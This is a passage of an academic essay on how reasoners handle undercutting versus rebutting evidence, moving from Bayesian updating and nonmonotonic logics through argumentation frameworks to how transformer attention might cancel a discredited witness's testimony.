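Suppose a father who may have taken a colour-distorting drug sees that his daughter's new bike looks green. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, keeps Jeffrey's rule but argues that the experience directly sets probabilities for all four combinations of whether the bike is green and whether he took the drug, before the rule applies. Separate probabilities for the colour and the drug would not be enough, because they don't determine the probabilities of the combinations. For example, someone who gives a ball a 0.7 probability of being red and 0.9 of being spherical may still give it anything from 0.6 to 0.7 of being both.

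Several other replies also object to Weisberg's choice of partition. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that rigidity clearly fails for that partition, so Weisberg should not have applied Jeffrey's rule to it. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) denies that every probability in the example must be rigid with respect to "red" and "not red". Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, argues that the rule allows undercutting once the partition captures the direct impact of the evidence.

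Weisberg had anticipated this kind of reply and objected that the partition would have to include every potential undercutter. He also objected that the update rule should determine how an experience combines with background beliefs, whereas here someone has to work that out before applying the rule. Miller answers that no version of the rule takes raw experience as its input, so the rule never determined this. That seems right, but it leaves unexplained how experience and background beliefs combine, which is the most interesting step. Gallow's rule doesn't clearly do better. Miller argues in *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* that it is a special case of Jeffrey's rule and is itself rigid.

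Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, gives up the last assumption instead. Sophia looks at a sock, and her probability that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. She then becomes certain that the lighting makes all socks look red, and Weisberg expects her to return to 0.1. Huber points out that if the experience changed only her belief about the colour, she has no idea whether her eyes, someone's testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality changed it. Learning about the lighting then gives her no reason to change her mind, and 0.9 is the correct answer. If she had even a slight hunch about the cause, such as a belief that she was relying on her eyes, the partition would have to include more than the sock's colour, and the problem would not arise.

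### What a reasoner has to keep

Huber's Sophia, like the man who forgot the witness, has a probability but nothing that connects it to a source. She can update that probability on independent rebutting evidence, but to respond to an undercutter she would need to know how much the undercut evidence contributed to it. Two listeners could both reach 0.9, one by starting at 0.5 and hearing a statement with a likelihood ratio of 9, and the other by starting at 0.1 and hearing one with a ratio of 81. If an independent witness with a ratio of 1/9 then contradicts the statement, both should move to 0.5. If the original statement instead turns out to be a guess, the first should return to 0.5 and the second to 0.1.

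A system that keeps only its current degree of belief therefore has no record of support that could be undercut. A system could instead record which cue moved the belief and by how much, or it could store probabilities for every combination of conclusion and defeater, as Miller proposes. The number of probabilities in Miller's proposal grows quickly, since one yes-or-no conclusion and ten possible defeaters have 2,048 combinations, and the proposal doesn't cover defeaters that nobody foresaw. Keeping the cue itself avoids both problems. The system can then work out its opinion again from the cue and whatever it has since learned, without any belief about where its previous opinion came from. In this respect, undercutting requires less than Sturgeon supposes, though it still requires more than a single probability.

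A transformer can keep the cue, because while the witness's statement remains in its input, later positions can attend to both the statement and the note that she was guessing. The model doesn't need a record that an earlier conclusion rested on the statement, because it can compute a new conclusion from both. Whether a particular model does this is an empirical question. By the time it reaches the note, it may already have condensed the statement into something like "probably black" at an intermediate position, and later positions may use only that. If someone replaces the file with a summary that says the car was probably black, the model is in the forgetful man's position, and the same may be true of claims it absorbed in training.

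## How nonmonotonic logic represents exceptions

A reasoner that keeps the witness's statement can reassess it later, but it also needs a way to mark when the usual conclusion no longer follows. Researchers in artificial intelligence have developed ways to do this since the 1970s, mostly without using probabilities. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, had no objection to using probabilities when people knew them, but he wanted a logic for cases where they didn't.

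Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If Γ and Δ are sets of premises, p is a conclusion and ⊨ means "entails", then:

if Γ ⊨ p, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ p

Suppose the listener's premises are that the witness said "black" and that whatever she says is true. They entail that the car was black, and still do if we add that she was guessing. To avoid this, the listener could weaken the second premise to "whatever she says is true unless she was guessing, or someone paid her, or she misheard the question", and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to listing exceptions to scientific laws in this way, because the lists are unwieldy and nobody can foresee every exception. The listener would also have to rule out every exception on the list before believing anything the witness said.

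In practice, people at first believe the witness and change their minds if they learn she was guessing. This is nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can remove a conclusion.

### Reiter's default rules

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default rule has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. Someone who accepts the prerequisite may accept the conclusion as long as the justification is consistent with everything else they accept. They don't need any evidence for the justification. The rule that birds fly is

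bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

which means "if x is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that x flies, conclude that x flies." If all we know about Tweety is that he is a bird, we conclude that he flies. If we then learn that he is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the justification becomes inconsistent with what we know, and the rule no longer applies.

This is a normal default, one whose justification is the same as its conclusion. Only information that contradicts the conclusion can block it. The car could still be black even if the witness was guessing, so a listener using a normal default would wrongly go on believing her after learning that she guessed.

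According to the encyclopedia, default logic fails to represent undercutting defeaters. That is true of normal defaults, but Reiter's general form allows the justification to contain more than the conclusion:

says-black : black and not guessing / black

News that the witness was guessing now blocks the rule without supporting "not black".

If a second witness has a similar rule for "not black", and both are honest, then applying either rule blocks the other. This produces two extensions (sets of beliefs that a reasoner can reach by applying the defaults), one containing "black" and the other "not black". A cautious reasoner, who accepts only what both extensions contain, is undecided about the colour. A reasoner who knows that the only witness was guessing is also undecided, but has a single extension, which contains neither "black" nor "not black".

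The philosopher John Horty proposed representing undercutting differently, by letting some default rules change the weight of others. As the encyclopedia describes it, an undercutter lowers a rule's weight below the threshold for applying that rule.

### A separate switch for each rule

Putting every exception into the justification would bring back the long list. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, replaced the list with a predicate, ab, for "abnormal". In slightly simplified notation, the rule for birds becomes

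bird(x) and not ab2(x) → flies(x)

The number 2 marks the respect in which the bird might be abnormal. McCarthy's method, circumscription, assumes that there are as few abnormalities as the facts allow, so a bird counts as normal unless something implies otherwise. Adding an exception takes one new line and leaves the rule as it was:

ostrich(x) → ab2(x)

McCarthy points out that this line only prevents us from using the rule about birds to infer that ostriches can fly; it doesn't imply that they can't. Concluding that an ostrich doesn't fly takes another rule, which has its own abnormality predicate in case some ostrich is an exception. The predicates are numbered so that an abnormality in one respect doesn't carry over to others. An ostrich is abnormal with respect to flying, but the rule that birds have feathers uses a different predicate, so it still applies.

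Suppose a rescue centre for injured birds lists one as fit to fly. Normally a vet would have examined its wings first, so the entry is a reason to think it can fly. If we learn that the bird is a penguin, we conclude that it can't. If we learn instead that nobody ever examined its wings, the entry is no longer a reason to think it can fly, and the bird may or may not be able to. To represent the missing examination, we need only one line, which makes the entry abnormal. To represent the penguin, we need two lines, one to switch off the rule about entries and one to conclude "does not fly".

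Without the first of the penguin's two lines, the rules would conflict, and we could infer that either the entry or the penguin was abnormal, but not which. A listener is in the same position when two honest witnesses disagree. But if the listener learns that one of them was guessing, they know which witness's rule not to apply.

Circumscription represents undercutting better than outweighing because, as McCarthy acknowledged, it doesn't weigh evidence. If three honest witnesses say "black" and one says "not black", either the one is abnormal or the three are. Circumscription ranks one set of abnormalities above another only if the first is a proper subset of the second. Neither set here contains the other, so the listener remains undecided, whereas the earlier calculation gave "black" a probability of 0.988.

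### Nute's defeaters

The logician Donald Nute's defeasible logic includes rules that can only block conclusions. *Interdefinability of Defeasible Logic and Logic Programming under the Well-Founded Semantics* (Maier, 2011) describes the logic's three kinds of rule. Strict rules have the form "if S, then definitely p", and defeasible rules have the form "if S, then normally p". The rules that only block conclusions, which Nute called defeaters, have the form "if S, then maybe p". An example is that a bird without intact flight feathers might not fly. This rule prevents us from concluding that the bird flies, but we can never use it to conclude that the bird doesn't.

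Maier labels such rules "undercutting", but they are not quite Pollock's undercutters. A defeater of this kind opposes a conclusion, whichever rule led to it, while Pollock's undercutter attacks the link between one reason and the conclusion. The difference comes from the conditions for proving a conclusion, which Antoniou, Billington and colleagues set out for one version of the logic in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*. To establish a claim by defeasible reasoning, the reasoner needs an applicable rule that supports it, and its negation must not be definitely provable. The reasoner must also show that every rule and defeater for the negation either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger rule for the claim.

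The difference matters when two independent rules support the same conclusion. Suppose the witness says that the car was black, and a traffic camera also shows a black car leaving the scene. The listener then learns that the witness was guessing. With an abnormality predicate, this news blocks only the witness's rule, so the listener can still conclude from the camera that the car was black. With the defeater "if she was guessing, then maybe the car was not black", the listener can't conclude "black" even from the camera, unless the camera's rule has priority over the defeater.

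The table compares these two ways of representing the guess with a second witness who says "not black", assuming no rule has priority over another.

| Evidence for "black" | Guess switches off the witness's rule | Guess is a defeater against "black" | Second witness says "not black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undecided | Undecided | Not black |
| First witness only | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
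| Camera only | Black | Undecided | Undecided |
| First witness and camera | Black | Undecided | Undecided |

Nute's defeater gives the same result as the undercutter when there is no evidence for "black", since neither can establish "not black". When there is camera evidence, the defeater gives the same result as the contrary witness. In the case with only the first witness, the defeater, the undercutter and the contrary witness all give the same answer.

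Giving the camera priority would solve the problem, but someone would have to do the same for every other way of concluding "black", including ways nobody has thought of yet. It is better to state the link as a separate presumption, that the witness was reporting what she saw, and make her rule depend on it. News that she was guessing then contradicts the presumption without affecting the camera's evidence. The presumption serves the same purpose as an abnormality predicate. Theories of argumentation treat defeat as a relation between arguments, and they can represent an attack on a single inference directly.

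Versions of defeasible logic also differ over whether a disputed claim can still count against another conclusion. Suppose two honest witnesses disagree about whether a car was black. Phone records suggest that the driver was a neighbour who owns only a white car, so a black car would be evidence that he wasn't driving. Most versions treat "black" as refuted once the witnesses have cancelled each other out. Nothing then counts against the phone records, and the reasoner concludes that the neighbour was driving. Maier calls this blocking ambiguity. Other versions propagate ambiguity, which means that the reasoner leaves open whether the car was black and, because it might have been, also leaves open who was driving.

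The second approach agrees with Pollock's view that evidence under provisional defeat can still block other conclusions. If the first witness was guessing and nobody else said "black", both approaches lead to the neighbour. So a system that propagates ambiguity treats undercut and outweighed evidence differently in its later conclusions, while one that blocks ambiguity may not.

### Byrne's suppression task

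People also withdraw conclusions when they are given more premises. Byrne (1989) tested this with three groups in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, and Dietz Saldanha and Kakas (2020) describe the experiment in *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task*. All three groups read that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she does have one. They then chose whether it necessarily followed that she will study late in the library, that she will not, or that she may or may not. In the first group, which read nothing else, 96% answered that she will. The second group also read that she will study late in the library if she has a textbook to read, and again 96% answered that she will. In place of the textbook sentence, the third group read that she will study late in the library if it stays open, and only 38% answered that she will.

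Dietz Saldanha and Kakas suggest that most of the third group were unsure whether the library would stay open, a doubt that hadn't occurred to the others. Byrne gave a similar explanation, arguing that everyday conditionals often leave out what people take for granted, according to Sakama (2024) in *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming*. Sakama represents the third group's reasoning by adding a condition to the original rule, so that the student studies late if she has an essay and the library is open. The reasoner then has to establish that the library is open, whereas an abnormality predicate would let the reasoner assume so until something suggested otherwise. Merely mentioning the condition seems to have stopped many people in the third group from assuming it was met.

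The effect resembles undercutting because the sentence about opening hours casts doubt on the step from the essay to the library, without suggesting that she has no essay or giving any positive reason to think that she will study elsewhere. But the resemblance is imperfect. The third group read about a condition that might fail, but weren't told that it had. News that the library was closed would have been a rebutter, because they could have concluded from it that she would not study there, whatever work she had to do. A purer undercutter would be the news that she has to write the essay at home, which would leave the textbook as a reason to expect her in the library.

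The textbook sentence had a different effect when people reasoned backwards, from her studying to the reason for it. When told that she would study late in the library, 71% of the first group inferred that she had an essay to finish, but only 13% of the second group did. This is similar to explaining away, although the second group had learned only that a textbook to read was another possible explanation, and had not been told that she had one.

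Later experiments also found suppression, though it was often weaker. In *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, Cariani and Rips (2015) found that across several studies a median of about half the participants still accepted the inference when they read an additional condition. In their own experiments, suppression persisted even when the instructions asked only whether the conclusion followed logically. *The Suppression Task Revisited* (2005) argues that Byrne's fixed answer choices left out one possible interpretation and may have distorted the results. It repeated the experiment with open-ended answers, and most of the patterns fitted closed-world reasoning, in which people assume that nothing relevant is happening beyond what they have reason to believe.

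But the experiments don't show that people use a nonmonotonic logic, because people's answers also fit Cariani and Rips's explanation of suppression, which keeps the ordinary definition of a valid argument. On their account, a conditional is true if, in every situation people are considering, its conclusion holds whenever its condition does. Mentioning the library's hours makes people also consider situations in which she has an essay but the library is closed. The first conditional isn't true across this wider range, so people no longer have the premise they need for the inference.

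### What a network would need

A neural network can implement a logic with abnormality predicates. Stenning and van Lambalgen propose such a logic, which is defeasible, in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008). *Semantic Interpretation as Computation in Nonmonotonic Logic* applies the approach to Byrne's data with spreading-activation networks, in which activity passes from unit to unit along the connections. There, a separate process reads the sentences and builds a network to fit them, whereas a language model must handle each new file with weights already fixed by training.

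A language model that treated the guessing witness as McCarthy's rules do would need an internal signal that means "do not rely on this statement". The signal would have to be inactive by default, since a model that required proof of reliability would rarely rely on any witness. It would have to activate in response to many kinds of evidence, such as that the witness was guessing, that someone had paid her or that she had her back to the road. Once active, it would have to stop her statement from supporting "black" without itself supporting "not black".

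The signal would also have to apply to her statement and not to the answer "black". A model that became less likely to answer "black" whenever a file mentioned guessing could get the one-witness case right. But if the file also included the camera footage, the model could wrongly remain undecided, as a reasoner using Nute's defeater would.

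## Attacks on inferences in argumentation frameworks

If we learn that the witness was guessing, this should defeat the argument based on her statement but not the argument based on the camera footage. Formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence, can represent this directly because it treats whole arguments as objects that attack one another.

### Dung's framework and the grounded extension

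The best-known kind of argumentation framework, the abstract argumentation framework, comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). It consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. It doesn't include the arguments' content, so we can draw it as dots joined by arrows.

A set of arguments defends an argument if it contains an attacker of each of that argument's attackers. A cautious reasoner accepts the grounded extension, for which *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives this procedure:

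E(0) = the empty set

E(k + 1) = all the arguments that E(k) defends

The reasoner first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, since they need no defence. In each later round, it adds any argument that the accepted ones defend. It stops when the set of accepted arguments no longer changes.

Let A be the argument that the car was black because the witness says so, and let U be the argument that her statement is no guide to the colour because she was guessing. U attacks A and nothing attacks U, so the procedure accepts U in the first round and then stops, leaving the listener with no accepted argument for "black".

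Now suppose the police discover that the note about guessing refers to a different witness. This gives an argument R, which attacks U. We accept R in the first round and add A in the second, since R attacks A's only attacker. This reinstates A without any new information about the car.

The table adds two cases with a second witness, whose statement gives an argument B for "not black". A and B attack each other. In the last row, V is the argument that the second witness was guessing.

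| Attacks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| U → A | U | U | U |
| R → U → A | R | R, A | R, A |
| A ↔ B | None | None | None |
| A ↔ B, V → B | V | V, A | V, A |

In the last row, an undercutter restores a conclusion instead of removing one. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* gives an example with the same outcome, which his reasoning program OSCAR could solve. An object called Fred looks red to an observer. The observer then learns that they are wearing blue-tinted glasses, and later Fred looks blue. Normally this would be a reason to think that Fred has changed colour. The glasses undercut that reason, so the observer should go on believing that Fred is red.

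*John Pollock's System* (Koons, 2021) describes a different procedure, which Pollock used for deciding what to believe. The reasoner marks arguments "defeated" or "undefeated" in every consistent way and accepts only those that are undefeated every time. If the witness was guessing, there is only one consistent way to mark the arguments, and A is defeated. If two honest witnesses disagree, there are two, one favouring each witness. Pollock's distinction between outright and provisional defeat is based on this difference.

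### Arguments with parts

Dung's framework takes the attacks as given, whereas ASPIC+ derives them from the arguments' structure. In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken (2013) explain that arguments in ASPIC+ start from premises and apply strict rules, which guarantee their conclusions, and defeasible rules, which don't.

Each defeasible rule can have a name, which is a sentence stating that the rule is applicable. Let d be the rule that if the witness says "black", the car was black. ASPIC+ then allows three kinds of attack on the argument that uses it:

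- A premise attack concludes that she never said "black".
- A rebuttal concludes that the car was not black.
- An undercut concludes that d is not applicable, because she was guessing.

An attack on one step also attacks everything built on that step. If the listener then infers from the car's colour that the neighbour wasn't driving, news of the guess attacks that longer argument too. Strict steps can't be attacked, so anyone who rejects the conclusion of a strict rule has to attack something earlier in the argument.

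In an example from Modgil and Prakken, the kind of attack can depend on how much of an argument someone has spelled out. A man believes that John was in Holland Park one morning and infers that John was in London. Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. Jan's testimony is a premise attack if the man took John's presence in the park as a premise, and a rebuttal if he inferred it from having seen John there. The man then learns that Jan is John's friend and that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning. This gives Jan a reason to lie, which undercuts the inference from his testimony to John's being in Amsterdam, so the man can keep his original belief.

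### When the strength of an argument matters

In ASPIC+, the user ranks arguments by strength. A rebuttal or an attack on an ordinary premise fails if the argument it attacks ranks strictly higher, but an undercut succeeds whatever the ranking. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) keeps this asymmetry, and *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) builds it into a newer variant of ASPIC+.

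*A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) explains why the relative strength of arguments matters for rebuttals but not for undercutters. Two witnesses who disagree give reasons for and against the same claim, so we have to decide which reason is better. An undercutter already amounts to a preference for not drawing the inference, so letting a strong inference override it would contradict that preference.

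They also show that undercuts can sometimes replace rankings. To conclude that Tweety the penguin doesn't fly, we can rank the argument from "penguin" above the argument from "bird", or add a rule that the rule about birds doesn't apply to penguins. But a ranking can't replace the undercut in Pollock's red light example, because no ranking of the arguments for and against "red" can express that the light makes the object's appearance uninformative.

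Given this asymmetry, strengthening a cue should eventually let it outweigh whatever opposes it, but should have no effect if the cue has been undercut.

The prediction holds exactly only when the undercutter is certain. Suppose there is a rumour that the witness was guessing, and nobody has an argument against it. In ASPIC+ the rumour defeats her testimony completely, however good a witness she would otherwise be. This is too strong, because the rumour may mean only a one-in-ten chance that she was guessing. If she would say "black" in half of her guesses, the likelihood ratio of her statement falls from 9 to about 6, and the probability that the car was black should still be 0.86. Modgil and Prakken allow a further argument to attack the undercutter, with strength deciding the outcome, but here the listener has no such argument, only a doubt about the rumour.

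A weaker form of the contrast still holds. Suppose the likelihood ratio of the witness's statement, if she was looking, is raised from 9 to 999. Against a second witness with a ratio of 1/9, the combined ratio rises from 1 to 111. With no second witness, her statement's ratio stays at 1 if she was certainly guessing. If there is a one-in-ten chance that she was guessing, it rises from about 6 to about 19, which is close to the ceiling found earlier for a witness who guesses that often, whereas an independent rebutter sets no such ceiling.

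Anyone testing the prediction needs to strengthen the cue carefully. Adding camera footage creates a separate argument for "black", which the news of guessing never attacked. Adding that the witness is absolutely certain may suggest that she wasn't guessing, and a return to "black" would then be reinstatement. Adding that she has excellent eyesight is better, because it makes her a better witness if she was looking at the road but is irrelevant if she had her back to it.

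### What the arrows leave out

After ASPIC+ determines which attacks succeed, it passes a bare graph to Dung's procedure, which loses some of the difference between undercutting and outweighing. If the two witnesses are equally good, the graph has arrows in both directions between A and B, whereas undercutting gives only the arrow from U to A. But if the second witness was much closer to the car, B ranks above A, so A's attack on B fails and only the arrow from B to A remains. Apart from the labels, this graph is the same as the one for guessing, and the procedure rejects A in both.

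The bare graph no longer shows that the listener may conclude "not black" in one case and nothing about the colour in the other, or what would happen if A became stronger. We would have to go back to the arguments' premises and rules to find out either.

Adding more arguments can partly restore the difference between rebutting and undercutting. If a camera also supports "black", B attacks that argument as well, while the news that the witness was guessing does not. An attack on every argument for a conclusion therefore suggests a rebutter but does not prove one, since news that the street was too dark to see colours would undercut both the witness and the camera.

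Preference-based frameworks add a strength ranking to the bare graph and ignore any attack on an argument that ranks above its attacker, but this doesn't solve the problem. In their tutorial, Modgil and Prakken object that such frameworks would let a strong argument survive an undercutter, and that the graph doesn't show which step of an argument an attack targets, so the ranking may compare the wrong things. Prakken, in *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, argues more generally that a model of preferences cannot leave the structure of arguments and the nature of attack unspecified.

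Another solution is to let arrows point at other arrows. *ABA+* (2016) names two formalisms of this kind, Extended Argumentation Frameworks and Argumentation Frameworks with Recursive Attacks, which represent preferences as attacks on attacks. In the case of the two witnesses, A and B still attack each other, and a further argument, that the second witness was closer, attacks the arrow from A to B. The graph then shows a mutual conflict that B won. In the case of the guess, the graph needs only the arrow from U to A, since A never attacked U.

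Frameworks can also contain support links, and some let arguments attack those links. We could then draw "she said black" and "the car was black" as separate dots, with a support link from the first to the second. A premise attack points at the statement, a rebuttal points at the conclusion, and an undercut points at the link. If the camera has its own support link to the conclusion, the undercut doesn't affect that link. We can then tell all three kinds of defeat apart without knowing what any of the dots mean.

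### Neural networks as argument graphs

A neural network is also a graph, and researchers have used argumentation theory to interpret it. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, studied feedforward networks, in which signals pass from the input through layers of nodes to the output. He treats each node as an argument whose strength lies between 0 and 1. A connection with a positive weight is a support, and one with a negative weight is an attack. Each argument also has a base score, the strength it would have if nothing supported or attacked it. The strength of argument a is

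strength(a) = φ( ln [base(a) / (1 − base(a))] + Σ weight(b, a) × strength(b) )

where the sum runs over every argument b with a link to a, and φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The function φ turns log-odds into a probability, so the formula starts with the log-odds of the base score and adds a fixed weight for each active input. This is the same calculation as for independent witnesses. With a base score of 0.5 for "black" and weights of 2.20 and −2.20, it gives the earlier result for two opposing witnesses. Potyka proved that an attacker and a supporter of equal strength always cancel when their weights are equal and opposite.

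A single node therefore handles rebuttal correctly but can't handle undercutting, which needs an interaction between the statement and the news of guessing. The news also can't attack the connection between the statement and "black", because every link in these graphs runs from one node to another. The network needs an intermediate node, which can be used in at least two ways.

In a blocking network, the statement affects "black" only through an intermediate node, H. The statement supports H with a weight of 10, the guess attacks it with a weight of −10, and H starts at log-odds of −5. H is therefore active only if there is a statement and no guess. H supports "black" with a weight of 2.20.

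In a counterweight network, the statement supports "black" directly with a weight of 2.20. The statement and the guess each support another node, K, with a weight of 10. K starts at −15, so it becomes active only if both are present, and it attacks "black" with a weight of −2.20.

| Statement | Guess | Strength of H | Strength of K | "Black" in blocking network | "Black" in counterweight network |
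|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No | Yes | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No | No | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two networks give the same answers, to two decimal places, in all four cases, but they differ internally. When the witness was guessing, nothing in the blocking network pushes towards "black", while the counterweight network has two opposite pushes of almost equal size. Someone who could see the weights and strengths could tell which network they were looking at.

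So we can recover an undercut from intermediate nodes, but not from the sign of one connection. The link from the guess to H is an ordinary attack on a node. If H meant "she said black", the link would be a premise attack, and if H meant "she saw a black car", it would be a rebuttal of an intermediate conclusion. To call it an undercut, we would have to check that some other node still represents what she said, that H only carries the statement's support to "black", and that the guess affects the answer only through H. If camera footage also supports "black", that support must bypass H.

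Logicians have a similar choice, because they can replace an attack on an inference with an attack on an added presumption, as in defeasible logic. Modgil and Prakken discuss this kind of proposal in their tutorial but prefer to keep defeasible rules, partly because some researchers have argued that such replacements give counterintuitive results. Potyka's graphs don't offer this choice, because only nodes can be attacked.

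The blocking network also doesn't fully follow ASPIC+'s rule that undercuts succeed regardless of strength. H adds up its inputs, so the guess blocks the statement only because its weight is large enough. This works as long as the statement's strength can't exceed 1. If it could reach 2, as it might with a different activation function, H would become active again and the discredited statement would no longer be blocked. Gating, which multiplies one signal by another, could avoid this limit.

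### From toy graphs to trained networks

These examples have a handful of nodes with known meanings. Potyka himself doubted that the approach would make trained networks easy to understand, because they are too large and too densely connected. Later work has tried to make the graphs smaller or choose better strengths for the links. *LRP-based argumentative explanations for neural networks* (Sukpanichnant, Rago and colleagues) builds the graph using relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network and divides the credit for it among the nodes. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020) allows more varied graphs, including some with three kinds of relation instead of two, but the relations still hold between arguments.

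A common way to shrink a graph is to merge nodes that behave alike. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, do this one layer at a time, recalculating the activations after each layer so that errors don't build up. They tested this on networks trained to classify breast tumours from 569 samples. For a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 nodes, the error in the compressed network's outputs was 0.0104, compared with 0.0131 when merging used the original network's activations. The mismatch between the original nodes and the merged ones was only slightly lower, at 0.408 compared with 0.434.

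Merging could destroy the structure that shows an undercut. Suppose the blocking network has another node, M, that is active when the witness said "black" and has no effect on the answer. If few witnesses in the data were guessing, H and M would be active in nearly the same cases, so a method that groups nodes by their activations might well merge them. Kim and Lee's method averages the incoming weights of merged nodes and adds up their outgoing weights. The guess would then attack the merged node with a weight of −5 instead of −10, and the compressed network would give "black" a probability of 0.75 when the witness was guessing. Such cases are rare, so the error would hardly affect the average over the data.

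In language models, researchers also don't know in advance what counts as an argument. In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) used the model's hidden states as arguments, taking the activations at each layer for the last few tokens of prompts to judge whether a claim was true or false. They used the model's output matrix to measure whether each state leaned towards "True" or "False". They then linked the states into a graph, from left to right within each layer and from the last state of each layer to the last state of the next. A link is a support if both states lean the same way and an attack if they lean opposite ways. The final strength of the last state gives the graph's verdict.

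This verdict matched the model's answer 83.6% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, 92.4% for Mistral-7B and 96.6% for Llama-2-13B, averaged over six datasets. Simply averaging the states' leanings gave 80.0%, 90.8% and 90.0%, so most of the agreement comes from the states rather than from the links between them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph is not significantly more faithful than simpler methods, such as reading a single state.

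The graph also depends heavily on how one reads the states. On three of the datasets, Chen and colleagues replaced the output matrix with a version tuned to predict the model's final answer from earlier layers. Agreement with a Llama model's answers rose from 86.6% to 93.2%, but the score for detecting false answers fell from 0.87 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. With the original matrix, the best sign of a false answer was disagreement among states in the middle layers. An outweighed cue might produce such disagreement, because some states would still favor the answer it supported, but so might a cue that the model cancels only in later layers.

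These graphs are poorly suited to finding undercuts for two reasons. First, the links depend on which way two states lean, and one state can "attack" another even if neither affects the other inside the model. Second, a state that meant "disregard this witness" would lean towards neither answer, so its initial strength would be zero. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, such a state passes on a compressed version of whatever reaches it from earlier states. The graph would therefore show the witness's statement passing through that state even if the state was blocking it in the model.

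## How a neural network could cancel a cue

Potyka's nodes only add up their inputs, so his graphs need an extra node before evidence that the witness was guessing can block the witness's statement. Transformer layers also add their outputs to the residual stream, but attention multiplies signals too, so one part of a file can control how much another part counts.

### What attention reads and what it writes

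Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information between positions in parallel. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), from the company that develops the Claude models, divides a head into two circuits. The query-key circuit decides which positions the head reads from. The value-output circuit decides what the head writes when it reads them. For a head at position q:

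score(q, s) = (x_q W_Q) · (x_s W_K) / √d

weight(q, s) = exp(score(q, s)) / Σ_j exp(score(q, j))

output(q) = Σ_s weight(q, s) × (x_s W_V W_O)

Here x_q is the residual stream at the reading position, x_s is the residual stream at a position it could read from, and d is the dimension of the query x_q W_Q and the key x_s W_K. Training fixes the four matrices. The weights over all positions sum to 1.

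Suppose an attention head at the last position in the file, where the model answers, reads the witness's statement with a weight of 0.9. The model's final step scores each possible answer, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds of one answer against the other. If no later layer interferes, the head adds weight × u to the log-odds of "black" against "not black", where u measures how strongly the vector it fetches favours "black". If u is 2.44, the head adds 2.20, the correct amount for a witness with a likelihood ratio of 9.

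A note that she was guessing could change either factor, depending on where it appears. If it comes after the statement, it can't change x_s, so it can't change the statement's key or value, but it can change the query at the last position. If it comes before the statement, the model could also mark the statement as unreliable, which might change the statement's key, its value or both.

A query can reduce attention to one witness's statement in particular. Suppose the last position carries a signal meaning "the first witness was guessing", and each statement carries a signal for who made it. The query-key circuit could lower the score by 5 when the guessing signal is paired with "said by the first witness", and leave it unchanged for "said by the second witness". Suppose also that before the note, exp(score) is 9 for the first witness's statement and totals 1 for everything else, which gives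 the weight of 0.9. Lowering the score by 5 divides the 9 by about 148, so the weight falls to 0.057 and the head's contribution to "black" falls from 2.20 to 0.14.

Subtracting from the score therefore acts almost like multiplying by zero in the output, which is gating. But anything that raised the statement's score by 5 would open the gate again.

### Four ways to stop a cue

Let g be 1 if the file reports that the witness was guessing and 0 otherwise, and let L be the log-odds of "black" against "not black". A transformer could stop her statement from deciding its answer in at least four ways:

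- Attention no longer fetches the statement. The weight w depends on g and is close to zero when g is 1, so L = w(g) × u.
- A head fetches the statement, but something scales it down by a factor k, so L = w × k(g) × u.
- A head fetches the statement, and another component adds an opposing vector of strength b, so L = w × u − b × g.
- A late layer overrides the answer. L stays at w × u, but the score of a different answer, such as "can't tell", rises above both.

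Failing to fetch the statement and scaling it down count as undercutting, as long as they affect this statement but not other evidence for "black". Adding a fixed opposing vector counts as outweighing, because it pushes towards "not black" even when there is no statement to oppose.

An override does neither. Suppose the scores are 2.20 for "black", 0 for "not black" and 5 for "can't tell". The model answers "can't tell" with probability 0.94, but "black" is still nine times as probable as "not black". If a user insisted on one of those two answers, the model would usually answer "black", based on a guess.

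An opposing vector can also be conditional. The counterweight in the earlier example became active only if the file contained both a statement and news of guessing. The table shows the probability of "black" when everyone who made a statement was guessing. The assumed push is 2.20 for each statement before any correction, and the same for camera footage of a black car.

| Evidence in the file | Gate | Fixed opposing vector | Conditional opposing vector | Override |
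|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guessed statement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Can't tell |
| No statement, only the news of guessing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Can't tell |
| Three guessed statements | 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.988 | Can't tell |
| One guessed statement and camera footage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Can't tell |

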